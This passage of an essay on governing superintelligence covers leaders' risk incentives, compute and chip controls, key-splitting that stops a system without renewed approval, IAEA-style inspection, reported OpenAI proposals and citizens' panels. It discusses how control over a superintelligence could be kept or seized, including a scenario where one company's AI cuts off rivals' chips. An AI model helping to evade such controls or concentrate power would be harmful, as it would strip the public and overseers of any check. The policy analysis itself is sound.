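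Small steps do not automatically make a leader more careful. If ten equal steps each carried a tenth of the public's gain, the possible loss and the private prize, her threshold would be 0.75 at every step. Small steps help because others can learn from an early failure and withdraw the system's authority before the system does much harm.

This stops working at the step after which nobody can withdraw the system's authority, and that step could be the most tempting. Suppose the earlier steps have given the public nine-tenths of its gain, but the leader gets her prize of 2 only when her control becomes permanent. The public would still lose 9 if this last step failed. With only 0.1 left to gain, the public should require a 0.99 probability of success, but the leader would accept 0.81. In this example, the public gives up very little by never taking the last step. In practice, people may not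 recognise which step is the last, since each extension of the system's authority can look much like the one before.

The Roman republic similarly limited its dictators, who for centuries served for at most six months. Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both commanded armies, so the Senate could not enforce the old rule.

A superintelligence also needs chips and electricity, which may be easier to control than its operators. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply of advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas export-controlled nuclear goods have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A slow answer would suggest that the chip was busy with unreported work.

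But a country that already has enough chips can ignore a threat to stop selling it more. Better algorithms could also reduce the number of chips a system needs. Outsiders should therefore secure the power to cut off a system's computing before the system gets much authority.

### Approval by parties who distrust each other

Madison doubted that officials could be made less self-interested. He preferred to divide power between people with opposed interests, who would block each other's attempts to take too much. Vermeule regards this as the US Constitution's main protection. Several rival companies or governments could share control of a superintelligence in the same way, and all of them would have to approve its deployment and any major change in its orders. No member of the group could then expect to get exclusive power by voting yes.

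In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a digital key among several people so that, for example, any four out of five could recover it, while three would learn nothing about it. A key split this way could lock a superintelligence. But anyone who obtained an unlocked copy would no longer need the others, so the system should stop running unless the key holders regularly renew their approval. They would also need independent engineers to check that it couldn't run without that approval.

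International approval also needs inspectors. Belfield proposes an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A separate agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if they met the agency's standards. This would put more pressure on importers than on the countries that supply the chips, including the United States, which may be the first to build a superintelligence. Belfield warns that such institutions could take years or decades to build.

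Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI* points out that North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors and left the agency. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. But inspectors can still warn other countries, and those countries had years to respond with sanctions and negotiations. A superintelligence might leave them much less time.

Parties with opposed interests can also agree at everyone else's expense. Three governments that fear each other might approve an unsafe system because each has been promised a share in running the world. Including members who would lose from such a deal reduces the danger, but their vetoes also make a good deployment easier to block.

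In seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Poland, a single member of parliament could end its session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments paid members to do so, and the state became too weak to stop Russia, Prussia and Austria from dividing it between them. A country that profits from the world as it is could use a similar veto to block a superintelligence indefinitely.

When failure is nine times as bad as success is good, some delay is usually worth accepting. But about 60 million people die every year, and a safe superintelligence might save many of them. Delay would also be more dangerous if a careless rival remained outside the agreement. One compromise is to let any member postpone deployment for a fixed period but require a second member's support to extend the delay. This would stop a single country from blocking the system forever, though a leader with only one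 opponent could wait out the delay.

### The three endgames Altman described

In October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's employees about three ways the race to build advanced AI might end. The Information first reported this in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, which, according to Huxiu, relied on two people familiar with the meeting. The article is evidence of what Altman discussed with staff, but not an official OpenAI plan.

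In the first outcome, an international body like the IAEA would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of computing power. In the second, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, the leading laboratories would merge into an organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. In the third, the "Eliezer plan", one company's self-improving AI would make that company so dominant that it could cut off its rivals' chips, or "melt everyone else's GPUs". The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes him as adding, "Obviously I think that one's terrible."

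The name of the third plan is misleading. In 2022, Yudkowsky gave burning all the world's GPUs as an example of how drastic an action might be needed to stop others from building dangerous AI, but he said he was not proposing it. The system he described in 2004 would not have put a company in charge. He now supports an international ban on building superintelligence.

Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) reports that Altman favoured the first option and planned to choose one for OpenAI to support within a year. International audits would make it harder to deploy an unsafe system, but each company would still control its own system. Audits done only before release could also miss a system that a company used internally. A merger would end the race between its members and give each a share of the prize. But its director could become extremely powerful,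 because no other company would be strong enough to resist.

According to Inc. Russia, Altman also complained that there were few workable proposals to limit the speed of AI development, and said that OpenAI could not let itself lose ground to its rivals for now. These statements are consistent, since a company can want a common limit without wanting to slow down alone. But until they agree on a limit, he and his competitors still have the same prize to gain.

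OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are already planning a smaller organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would resemble the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Huxiu reports that the companies disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave this to others. Meta and Nvidia oppose the plan because they think it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Meta and Nvidia have commercial reasons to object, but the three founders do share an interest in rules that let all of them deploy. They may therefore agree on a standard that is too low, even if they expose each other's false claims.

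### Limits on each increase in capability

The November proposal is better sourced, because Altman and Brockman published it themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how much more intelligent than people AI can become. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. At the first, the main test would be whether people could still monitor the system.

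Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Pachocki published eight days earlier. But OpenAI's leaders had made a similar proposal in 2023, for an international inspectorate and an agreed cap on how fast AI capabilities could grow each year. In June 2026 OpenAI again called for an international organisation that could help slow AI development when necessary.

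An enforced limit on AI capability would shrink the prize, because nobody could get a system far beyond everyone else's. But a president with an army of obedient robots could still ignore soldiers who refused his orders, even if the robots were no more intelligent than ordinary soldiers. The limit would therefore have to come with rules about who can command these systems and how many copies one person can control.

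Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Better models have lower scores. If a low score triggered a limit, a company would gain by making its model look worse. It could test the model on unusually difficult text, or give the model tools that made it more powerful without changing its score. Altman and Brockman would also use other tests. It would help if outsiders chose the texts and ran all the tests.

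Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman acknowledged in a separate post that the proposal was "a high-level idea" and that the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). So far, the proposal has not reduced the companies' prize.

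### Citizens chosen by lot

Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but that the company did not yet know how to arrange this. One possibility is a panel of citizens chosen by lot, like a jury.

The panel's members would have a stake in the result, but they could not expect to run the system afterwards. That difference would answer a leader who invoked the rule of necessity, which lets a conflicted judge decide when everyone else has the same conflict. But the panel would need members from many countries, because Americans might all gain from a system that made the United States dominant.

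A panel would be poorly placed to judge whether a superintelligence's training had worked, but it could do more to correct a leader's willingness to take risks. Independent experts could estimate the probability of success, and the panel could decide beforehand what probability was high enough and whom the system should serve. Panel members would still depend on whoever explained the choice to them, so companies and governments should not control the briefings, and critics should have time to respond.

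In 2004, British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly how the provincial parliament should be elected, a question on which politicians had an obvious conflict of interest. The 160 members, nearly all chosen at random from volunteers, studied the alternatives for most of a year and voted 146 to 7 for a new system. In a referendum the next year, 57.7 per cent of voters supported it, but the government had required 60 per cent, so the old system stayed. If a panel on superintelligence could only make recommendations, the people with the most to gain could still set the conditions for accepting them.
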